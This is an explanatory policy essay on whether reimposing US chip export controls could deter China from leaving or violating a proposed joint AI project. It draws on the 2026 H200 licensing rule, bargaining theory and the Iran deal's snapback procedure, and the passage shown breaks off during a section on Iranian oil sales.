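# Reimposing Chip Export Controls on China After It Leaves or Breaks a Joint AI Project

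## Relaxed chip controls, a joint AI project and the meaning of snapback

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from buying the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. Some researchers now propose a joint AI project, in which several governments would together sponsor and oversee the development of advanced AI, and would like China to take part. No such project exists as of December 2026.

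China would probably not join a joint AI project while its partners refused to sell it chips. Suppose it joins, and the United States and its allies ease their controls. For two years Chinese companies buy AI chips, fill data centres with them and equip factories with foreign tools. Then China leaves. Its former partners can stop the next shipment, but can they take back what has already arrived? If not, how much does China lose by leaving?

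### What the controls cover

The goods at issue depend on one another. An accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside its processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Engineers lay out the chip's billions of transistors with specialised design software. A factory then needs lithography machines to print the patterns, etching tools to carve the layers and deposition tools to build them up. All of this requires know-how, both in designing chips and in running a production line so that most of the chips it makes work.

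The US imposed controls on these goods in stages. In August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring licences for software used to design the most advanced type of transistor. Its October 2022 rules covered powerful accelerators and the equipment for advanced chip factories. They also barred Americans from helping such factories in China without a licence, which is the most direct control on know-how. BIS lowered the limits in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips to fit just under them. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more tools. These rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also apply to many foreign products made with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands, home to several of the leading toolmakers, have their own controls.

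The export controls have gaps. Those on chipmaking equipment dealt mainly with complete systems, so the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Commerce Department to write controls on components and sub-systems, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. Easing one control can also loosen another, because a licensed H200 chip takes scarce high-bandwidth memory to China with it. Moolenaar (2026), the chairman of the House select committee on China, complained to the Commerce Department that Chinese orders seemed to require memory that American customers would otherwise get.

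How much this matters depends on how powerful one expects AI to become. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites the historian Chris Miller, who traces the 2022 controls to a judgement in the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. It also reports Sullivan and Feldman's argument in *Foreign Affairs* that if AI is heading for superintelligence, Washington should tighten controls on every layer of the supply chain as far as it can enforce them. Governments are unlikely to pool their AI development in a joint project unless they expect something like superintelligence, and on Sullivan and Feldman's reasoning, relaxing controls would do the most harm in that case.

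### The proposals

Three recent proposals raise the question, and only one of them is a joint AI project.

Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included for their place in the chip supply chain. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need the organisation's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs). The United States would hold 52% of the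 votes.

Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because it presumes Washington would refuse that. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Members could buy frontier chips, which the draft treaty describes as "H100s or better" (the H100 is an Nvidia accelerator from 2022). Non-member countries that train no frontier models without permission would be "in good standing" and could use the project's models and trade in AI products. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

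This design therefore includes relief from chip controls, because a Chinese member would have a right to frontier chips and today's American rules allow only chips well short of the frontier. The choice of founders also matters for reimposition. They include most of the countries whose toolmakers would have to stop selling again, but not Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's accelerators. The note is tentative and says its specifics are almost certainly off.

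The other two proposals limit AI development, and neither sets up a shared developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any set of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in monitored facilities. The coalition would use export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs to counter the spread of dangerous AI. China would help run these controls and would become a target only if it left.

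The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), better known as Plan A, is a recommended scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, describes a joint regulatory regime in which the two governments would together control the supply of new chips and move existing chips into data centres that each side could audit. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train the models.

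Plan A is the most explicit of the three about what happens to hardware if the deal fails. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, warned that computing power keeps growing while a deal holds, so if the deal collapses, the race resumes with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much of it as before. His answer is to destroy the data centres built after the deal. This is much more drastic than restoring an export control, and it shows that he expects a return to the old rules to achieve little by itself.

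### The position in December 2026

Washington has already relaxed some chip controls on China, for reasons unrelated to a joint project. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. FDD (2025), a think tank that opposed the decision, said the H200 was nearly six times as powerful as the H20, the best Nvidia chip then permitted for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed with a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a press release that controlled H200 sales would strengthen America's technology ecosystem (BIS, 2026).

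The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), kept the licence requirement but changed the standard for judging applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000. This is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By its published specifications, an H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, comes to about 20,900, so close to the limit that BIS may well have set it with that chip in mind. Data must also move between the chip and its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

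The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

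The volume cap is fairly loose. If American customers have received a million H200s, half a million may go to China. But the cap depends on American sales, so it will stop rising once American buyers switch to newer models.

The 25% charge is a tariff, separate from the rule's conditions. According to a law-firm note on JD Supra, the government put it into effect alongside the rule under Section 232, a statute that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule. The testing requirement helps the government collect the tariff because chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing before they can go on to China.

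Many controls remain in place. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips are still off limits to Chinese buyers, and BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. The rule did not relax controls on chipmaking equipment or design software. In November 2026, BIS also moved to stop Chinese companies from leasing Nvidia computing power in third countries.

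On 19 November 2026 Congress made the licensing figures public. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gave the exact number approved from December 2025 to May 2026 as 879,868. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100 and an MI325X somewhat faster, so the approvals amount to at least about 880,000 H100-equivalents. The buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Baidu, with 43,000.

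EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the tables, dated 11 May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told a House hearing, in testimony covered by Legis1, that very few H200s had shipped, although BIS had approved about $10 billion of licences for them. Deliveries later picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but it then stopped shipping them. A Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes the company's interim chief executive, who gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies import the chips had also held sales down.

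Diplomacy over AI has continued alongside the chip trade. While Trump was visiting Beijing in May 2026, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared H200 licences for about ten Chinese firms, according to The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make* (2026). Trump has said the two countries could work together on "guardrails" for AI, and in September the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China. But each government is keeping its own AI industry, and the talks are far from an agreement to develop AI together.

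### Relief, reimposition and snapback

Relief means any loosening of export controls on China. It can take three forms, each with a recent example. The January rule is relief by regulation, and the 879,868 approvals are relief by licence. The third form is non-enforcement. On 31 May, BIS issued guidance that, according to Legis1, appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. If that reading is right, the guidance weakened the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China without repealing it.

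Reimposition means putting relaxed controls back by any procedure. Officials might rewrite the rule, refuse or revoke licences, or start enforcing restrictions they had stopped enforcing. Each of these requires someone to decide to act, and the relief continues until they do.

Snapback is reimposition arranged in advance, so that controls return unless someone acts to stop them. The term became familiar through the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. It is designed so that chip shipments to China stop if governments hesitate or disagree, whereas under ordinary reimposition they would continue. A simple version is an export licence that expires every six months unless officials renew it.

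Either way, snapback restores a control on movement. The EAR govern exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. If Washington allowed an accelerator into a data centre in Shenzhen and it stays there, there is no further movement for a licence requirement to block. The analysis therefore has to separate the stock of chips or tools that China already holds from the flow still arriving each year. If deliveries during China's membership matched the pace of approvals in early 2026, about 880,000 chips every six months, China would have about 3.5 million after two years. Reimposing controls would stop further deliveries of about 1.8 million a year, but the 3.5 million already there would keep running.

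It also matters whether China's defection, meaning its departure from what it agreed, is a withdrawal or a violation. A withdrawal is public and has a date, so nobody needs to prove it, though China could stock up on chips before announcing it. A violation, such as a secret training run, may stay hidden for months, and the other members may then argue over whether it happened. Chips keep arriving during the detection lag, which is the time between the violation and the other members' agreement that it happened.

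Forethought's draft sets different penalties for leaving the project and breaking its rules. If China left but trained no frontier models without permission, it could remain in good standing, though it would give up its right to frontier chips and keep only its trade in AI products. If it trained such a model in secret, it could lose both. The conditions in the January 2026 rule concern American supply, customer screening and chip testing, and none of them depends on what the Chinese government does with AI.

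## When a threat to reimpose controls is credible

A joint AI project could make chip sales depend on China's conduct, which the January rule does not do. The link would restrain China only if Chinese leaders expected it to hold when they tested it. For that, three conditions have to be met:

1. Reimposition costs China more than defection gains it.
2. The United States would rather reimpose the controls than let the matter pass.
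3. China believes that relief will continue for as long as it complies.

All three conditions could hold on the day China joins and fail two years later, because each year of chip sales makes China less dependent on future sales and American companies more dependent on Chinese customers.

### How relief can undermine the deal

Political scientists call this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason states fail to reach one is that no higher authority can enforce it, and one side can see that the other will later have good reason to break it.

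Fearon's main case is a state whose power is growing. It would like to promise its neighbour that it will keep its demands moderate, but once it is stronger it can get more by demanding more. The neighbour knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage, even if neither side misreads the other.

Bargaining can also break down when two states are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. AI chips pose a similar problem. Washington might be content for China to own four million accelerators if it kept the project's rules, but with that many chips China would have less to lose by leaving and could ask for better terms to stay.

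Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out when such bargains fail. Fighting would destroy part of what the two sides are dividing, so peace leaves a surplus that the rising state can use to compensate its rival. The bargain breaks down when power shifts in a single step by more than this surplus. Suppose a conflict would destroy a fraction *d* of the total, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state fights now whenever Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If *d* is 20%, it fights when the jump is more than 25 percentage points.

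Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each concession shifts power only slightly. The states never fight because no single demand is worth a war, so the weakening side keeps conceding. Chip shipments probably fit this model, since governments can make them as small as they like. Washington would then risk letting one minor violation after another go by. Other changes come in larger jumps, such as a chip factory that starts to work well without foreign help, or an AI system that can take over most AI research. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

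Fearon argues that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit now to fighting later, it would keep its bargaining power as its rival grew and would not need to attack early. Snapback is an attempt to make this kind of commitment with export controls, so that a later and perhaps more reluctant administration does not have to decide whether to reimpose them. It may ensure that the controls return, but how much they hurt China still depends on how many chips it has by then.

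### The bite

The bite is the share of its expected computing power that China loses within a given time after reimposition. Let *K* be the stock of chips in China when the controls return, *m* the number it would have imported each year, and *h* the number its own factories make each year, all in H100-equivalents. With continued relief China would have *K* + (*m* + *h*)*T* after *T* years. Without imports it has *mT* less, so

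bite = *mT* / (*K* + (*m* + *h*)*T*)

The formula leaves out chip retirements. As old chips fail or go out of date, recent imports make up more of what remains, so reimposing controls would have a somewhat larger effect than calculated.

Reimposing controls would leave China with a chip shortfall that starts small, because China would keep the chips it already has, and grows as the lost imports add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China holds 4 million H100-equivalents, equal to two years of imports, and would otherwise import 2 million and make 1 million each year. Six months after the controls return, it would have 4.5 million instead of 5.5 million, a shortfall of 18%. After two years, it would have 6 million instead of 10 million, a shortfall of 40%.

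If relief had also covered chipmaking equipment and had raised Chinese output to 3 million a year, the bite with the same stock would be smaller, at 15% after six months and 29% after two years. In the very long run the bite approaches *m*/(*m* + *h*), which is 67% in the base example and 40% with the larger factories, provided that the factories keep running without foreign suppliers. Relief on equipment therefore weakens reimposition only a little in the first months but much more later.

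### Detection lag and stockpiling

These figures apply only if the controls return on the day China defects. After a secret violation, imports continue until the violation is detected and the other members change their rules. If this takes *L* years in all, the numerator becomes *m*(*T* − *L*), with *T* counted from the violation.

Stockpiling has much the same effect. If China plans to leave, it can buy next year's chips this year. In the base example, bringing forward 1 million chips, or six months of imports, would offset the loss exactly as a six-month lag would. A country that both stockpiled and hid its violation for six months would have a full year before its computing power fell below what it had expected.

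| Invented example | Bite after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 18% | 29% | 40% |
| Chinese output of 3 million a year | 15% | 22% | 29% |
| Base case, six-month lag | 0% | 14% | 30% |
| Base case, six-month lag and 1 million chips stockpiled | 0% | 0% | 20% |

China might also hide chips when it joins. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would cover even small clusters from the start, but they mention a staged alternative in which countries would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. They concede that staging might give states more opportunity to conceal chips. If China concealed 1 million in the base example, its partners would expect a bite of 18% after six months, but the true figure would be 15%.

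The lag is hard to estimate because nobody has run such a system. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that if the host country let inspectors in, they could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of methods needed years of research. They also warned that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run. Inspectors would then have to watch fairly small sites as well as the largest data centres.

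### Why the early months matter most

A loss that started slowly and grew towards 67% would be a heavy penalty if AI progress took decades, but it may be a light one if progress takes only a year or two.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. If the country that is behind (the follower) secretly resumes work, the leader has to detect this and respond before the follower catches up. In Gan's illustrative calibration, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. The time falls because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, even at the start. Chip relief would move China towards that case. In the base example, 4.4 months of reimposed controls would deprive China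 of about 14% of its computing power, even if its partners acted on the first day.

The effect on research would be even smaller. Gan assumes that the speed of AI research rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so four times as many chips would double the speed. On that assumption, an 18% loss slows research by about 10% and a 40% loss by about 23%. Ignoring the help that better AI gives to research, reimposition would put Chinese researchers about nine days behind after six months and about three months behind after two years. The government could shorten even this delay by taking chips away from commercial services, in which case the harm to China would be mainly economic. In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, which is more than the whole two-year loss.

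The harm from a three-month delay depends on when it comes. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months. In Gan's model, the second half of that progress takes only about three months. A three-month delay could therefore decide who reaches that level first, but controls that take two years to cause such a delay would come too late. These timelines are assumptions about an uncertain future, though the sense of urgency is common in the industry. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), for example, argues that only a limited period remains to set the terms of competition with China.

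Controls also come too late for any model China has already trained. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that if monitors discover a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model, they have learned of it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on openly released models, notes that chip controls may slow the training of later models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the ones it has.

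Under Forethought's draft, a country that lost its good standing would lose access to AI products and the project's models as well as chips. Losing the products and models might hurt sooner than a halt in chip deliveries, especially if Chinese companies had come to rely on those models.

### Whether Washington would act

A threat to reimpose controls is credible if the government would be better off carrying it out after discovering a violation. In Gan's model, this is true when the strategic position the country recovers, weighted by its chance of surviving the renewed race, exceeds the sum of the added development cost and the added risk of catastrophe. With Gan's illustrative values, the benefit is 1.2 and the added cost and risk total 0.8, so the threat is credible. It would not be if the benefit were more than a third smaller.

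In that model, the response is to restart one's own AI development. Reimposing chip controls would recover less, because controls affect only the chips that have not yet arrived, so they benefit Washington less as China's stock grows. Reimposing them would probably also hurt the US more over time, as chipmakers plan their production around Chinese orders and Beijing finds more ways to retaliate. The US government would also lose a small amount of revenue. Its 25% charge on the licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October would come to about $600 million.

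Restoring a rule is also easier than enforcing it. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2014) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that states that impose sanctions often have reasons not to enforce them against their own firms. The May guidance on Blackwell chips may be an example, if it was as lenient as it appeared. Chinese leaders who saw that could reasonably expect a restored rule to be strict but leniently enforced.

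Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow from it. He suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or a suspension of market access. This seems sensible, because if the only penalty were to end all chip sales, an American president would be tempted to overlook anything short of a flagrant violation. A brief suspension of deliveries would do the United States little harm, but it would also do China little harm, so it would suit only minor breaches.

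### Whether China would trust the relief

A threat works only if the target can escape the punishment by complying. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that governments neglect "coercive assurance", the promise not to punish a target that complies. Estimates of how often American threats have succeeded range from 18% to 31%, although the United States is usually much stronger than its target. Pauly attributes many of the failures to targets who expected to be punished whether or not they complied. In the 1990s, Iraqi leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions on them, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

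Pauly describes a dilemma in which a government that makes its threat more believable tends to make its assurance that it won't punish compliance less so. Snapback for chips would have this problem. If any one member could trigger it, China would have good reason to expect punishment if it cheated, but also reason to fear that a hostile member would trigger it over an unrelated quarrel.

Several of the fears that Pauly finds in past cases would apply to China. One is the fear that the other side has more than one grievance. South Africa's government saw little point in giving way over nuclear weapons while it faced sanctions over apartheid, and Washington restricts technology sales to Chinese companies over military ties and human rights as well as AI. Another is the fear that someone else will impose the punishment anyway. Congress could pass a new law, or the Netherlands could keep its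 own controls on lithography machines. China could also lose supply without being punished, since the January rule ties its purchases to American sales.

The record of the United States makes its promises to countries that comply less credible. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, after the United States and Britain had worked hard to persuade Muammar Qaddafi that they would not attack him once he disarmed. In 2011 their air forces helped to overthrow him. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Libya together with the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, when the United States reimposed sanctions despite evidence that Iran was complying (CNAS 2019). It concludes that sanctions will remain useful against the spread of nuclear weapons only if countries receive the benefits that the United States promises them.

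Governments can reduce doubts about whether relief will last. In the talks with Iran, the Obama administration separated its demands over the nuclear programme from its complaints about missiles and foreign policy, and Iran got the sanctions separated in the same way. A joint AI project could likewise list the chip controls that depend on compliance with its rules and keep them out of other disputes. If China still doubted that relief would last, it would have strong reason to stockpile chips and build up its own chip factories even while it complied, and both would weaken the effect of reimposing controls.

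### What inspectors would learn

Closer monitoring would shorten the detection lag, but China might not accept it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the monitoring needed to deter cheating on an arms control agreement can also show the other side where to strike. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring deters cheating without leaving the monitored side too vulnerable to attack. In their model, the two sides could always reach an agreement if monitoring carried no military risk, however strong the temptation to cheat.

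One of their main cases is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow the regime. The inspectors could not establish that the programmes were gone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which they could count by ordinary espionage without sending anyone into a shipyard.

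Data centres fall somewhere in between. Daley observes that their size and heavy power use make them fairly easy to find, but that the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Someone checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly China can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. They settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

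Export controls give China another reason to be wary of inspections. Inspectors who count its chips are measuring *K*, and if they also visit its factories, they may learn which foreign parts are running short. Washington could use that knowledge to reimpose controls when they would hurt China most. China might therefore insist on looser inspections and a longer detection lag.

### Whether the threat has to be certain

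A threat can deter without being certain. Pauly makes a similar point about assurances, arguing that targets sometimes accept a considerable risk of unfair punishment to avoid a worse one. Gan's model allows a rough test of how likely detection must be. In its illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and responds. Successful cheating therefore gains 0.7 over complying, and timely detection lowers the cheat's payoff by 2.2 from what successful cheating would have brought. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying, since 0.7 is about 32% of 2.2.

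That result assumes a severe penalty, the return of an all-out race. Reimposed chip controls would probably harm China less. If they did half as much harm, the chance of punishment would have to be 64% to deter it, and if they did a third as much, 95%. If the harm were less than 0.7 units, even certain punishment would not deter China. A large Chinese stock of chips could reduce the harm below that level.

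A violation is punished only if the other members discover it and then act. If discovery is 60% likely, and action after discovery is also 60% likely, punishment is only 36% likely. That would be just enough to deter a violation at Gan's full penalty, but far too low at half the penalty.

A threat that is barely strong enough to deter gives little protection if China tries anyway, perhaps because its leaders value an AI lead more than outsiders suppose. At a 32% chance of detection, an attempt succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for that much, and the most monitoring they would pay for still lets about half of all attempts succeed.

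## How the Iran deal's snapback worked

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a procedure meant to make action on a known violation almost automatic. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union) agreed to lift sanctions. The deal cut Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by two-thirds and its stock of enriched uranium by 98%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored compliance. On 20 July 2015 the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

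### The procedure

Resolution 2231 lifted the sanctions that the Council had imposed on Iran from 2006 onwards. Paragraphs 11 to 13 set out how they would return:

1. Any state that is a participant in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes amounts to "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has thirty days to vote on a resolution that would continue the relief. If no member has submitted a draft after ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
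3. If the notifying state reports within the thirty days that the issue is resolved, the relief continues.
4. If it does not, and the Council has not adopted the resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A state can take the first step, notification, without proving a violation or having a court or the IAEA confirm one. Mishra's *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* quotes the British ambassador telling the Council in 2025 that triggering snapback required only a notification. The procedure therefore cuts the detection lag, because the members need not agree that a violation happened, but it does not shorten the time needed to discover one.

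The procedure is famous for the vote in its second step. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto it. If new sanctions on Iran had required a resolution, either Russia or China could have blocked them. Under paragraph 11, the Council instead votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a Russian veto would help bring the sanctions back. To protect Iran, Russia would have to find nine votes and persuade the United States, Britain and France not to veto the resolution.

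The drawback of this design is that a single participant can end the relief for everyone, with or without good reason. It also gave Iran no protection. Iran was a participant too, but if it had notified the Council that the United States was breaking the deal, the procedure would have ended by restoring sanctions on Iran. Its only real remedy was to stop complying. Paragraph 13 records Iran's statement that it would treat any return of the sanctions, "in whole or in part", as grounds to do so. Anyone who used snapback therefore had to expect that the limits on Iran's programme would end too.

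Paragraph 14 protects companies that did business with Iran in good faith. The restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed before they return, provided the work is consistent with the deal and with the old resolutions. Read literally, this protection is narrow, because a contract to deliver something the old resolutions banned would not qualify. The European Union was more generous when it restored its own sanctions in September 2025. It let companies carry out contracts concluded before 30 September if they finished by 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *Reimposition of UN Mandated Sanctions Against Iran* (2025).

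Under paragraph 8, the snapback procedure and the rest of the resolution would lapse on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, unless the sanctions had already returned. After a lapse, the Council could have restored the sanctions only by passing a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

### The American exit

The United States broke the deal first, without using snapback. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and began to restore American sanctions, although Iran was complying. Those sanctions were imposed under American law, so they didn't need a UN vote. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year and then began to exceed them.

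The American withdrawal from the Iran deal is the most damaging precedent for a government deciding whether to trust an American promise about chips. Inspectors had confirmed that Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, but a new president still withdrew sanctions relief because he thought his predecessor had made a bad deal. US relations with China differ from those with Iran, and a joint AI project might have more support in Congress than the Iran deal had. But the same president is in office in 2026, and China watched the withdrawal as a party to the deal.

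In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the UN procedure as well. It argued, in a legal document circulated by the United Nations (2020), that the deal was a non-binding political arrangement, separate from the resolution. Leaving the deal, it said, did not affect its rights under the resolution, which listed the United States as a participant. Most other Security Council members answered that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other country applied them.

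The resolution had no rule for deciding who still counted as a participant and gave no one the authority to settle disputes about it. In practice, the notice's effect depended on how many governments treated it as valid, and in 2020 very few did.

### Thirty days in 2025

Britain, France and Germany (the E3) gave notice on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had been openly exceeding the deal's limits for six years. Its stock of enriched uranium was more than 8,400 kilograms, over 40 times what the deal allowed, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). It was also running thousands of advanced centrifuges and had cut back monitoring. Any of the three governments could have acted alone at any time. None did until seven weeks before the procedure expired, which was about three weeks before the last day a notice could have run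 its full thirty days.

The E3 waited even though Iran's breaches were public, because they preferred to negotiate and knew that using the procedure would end whatever limits Iran still observed. A chip deal that lets any one member reimpose controls could face the same delay, since that power may go unused for years if each member sees some reason to wait.

The notice was partly an attempt to bargain. The E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back into its nuclear sites, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran had stopped cooperating with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June. On 9 September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to restart inspections, but the E3 did not think this was enough because the agreement set no dates for access to the bombed sites.

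Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, gave a different account, reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025). He suggested that Iran and France had made progress on an extension but that France could not get American approval. If so, Iran's way out of the sanctions depended on the United States, which had left the deal seven years earlier and had just bombed Iran. The deal had never required Iran to restart talks with the United States.

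South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put the required draft to a vote on 19 September. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it. Nine members voted against and two abstained, so it failed without needing an American, British or French veto. On 26 September the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months, and members split the same way. The sanctions returned at 00:00 Greenwich Mean Time on 28 September, the evening of 27 September in New York.

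### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Three weeks later, the Chinese, Iranian and Russian envoys argued in a joint letter that the E3 had no standing to invoke snapback, because they had stopped meeting their own commitments and had skipped the deal's dispute procedure (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, 2025). On this view, the E3's notice had no effect, so Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October.

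This resembles the argument that defeated the United States in 2020, except that the Europeans had never left the deal and most of the Council now supported them. UN officials treat the sanctions as back in force. The restored measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms sales to Iran, restrict its missile programme and prohibit it from enriching uranium.

Snapback also revived the Council's sanctions committee and a panel of experts to report on violations. The panel was again subject to the Council's ordinary rules, which require the Council to approve panel members by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The secretary-general proposed a list, but the Council never approved it, so the panel had no members throughout its first year. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to renew the panel's mandate.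 Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution.

Resolution 2231 thus protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not their monitoring. The US deputy ambassador complained that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). France said it would study other ways to ensure enforcement. One model is the team that several governments set up outside the Council after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

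### The effect on oil sales

Oil is Iran's main source of foreign currency, and China buys roughly 90% of Iran's oil exports. UN sanctions affect the banks, ships and insurers that this trade relies on, though they do not ban the sales themselves. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expected the sanctions at least to raise costs and disrupt deliveries.

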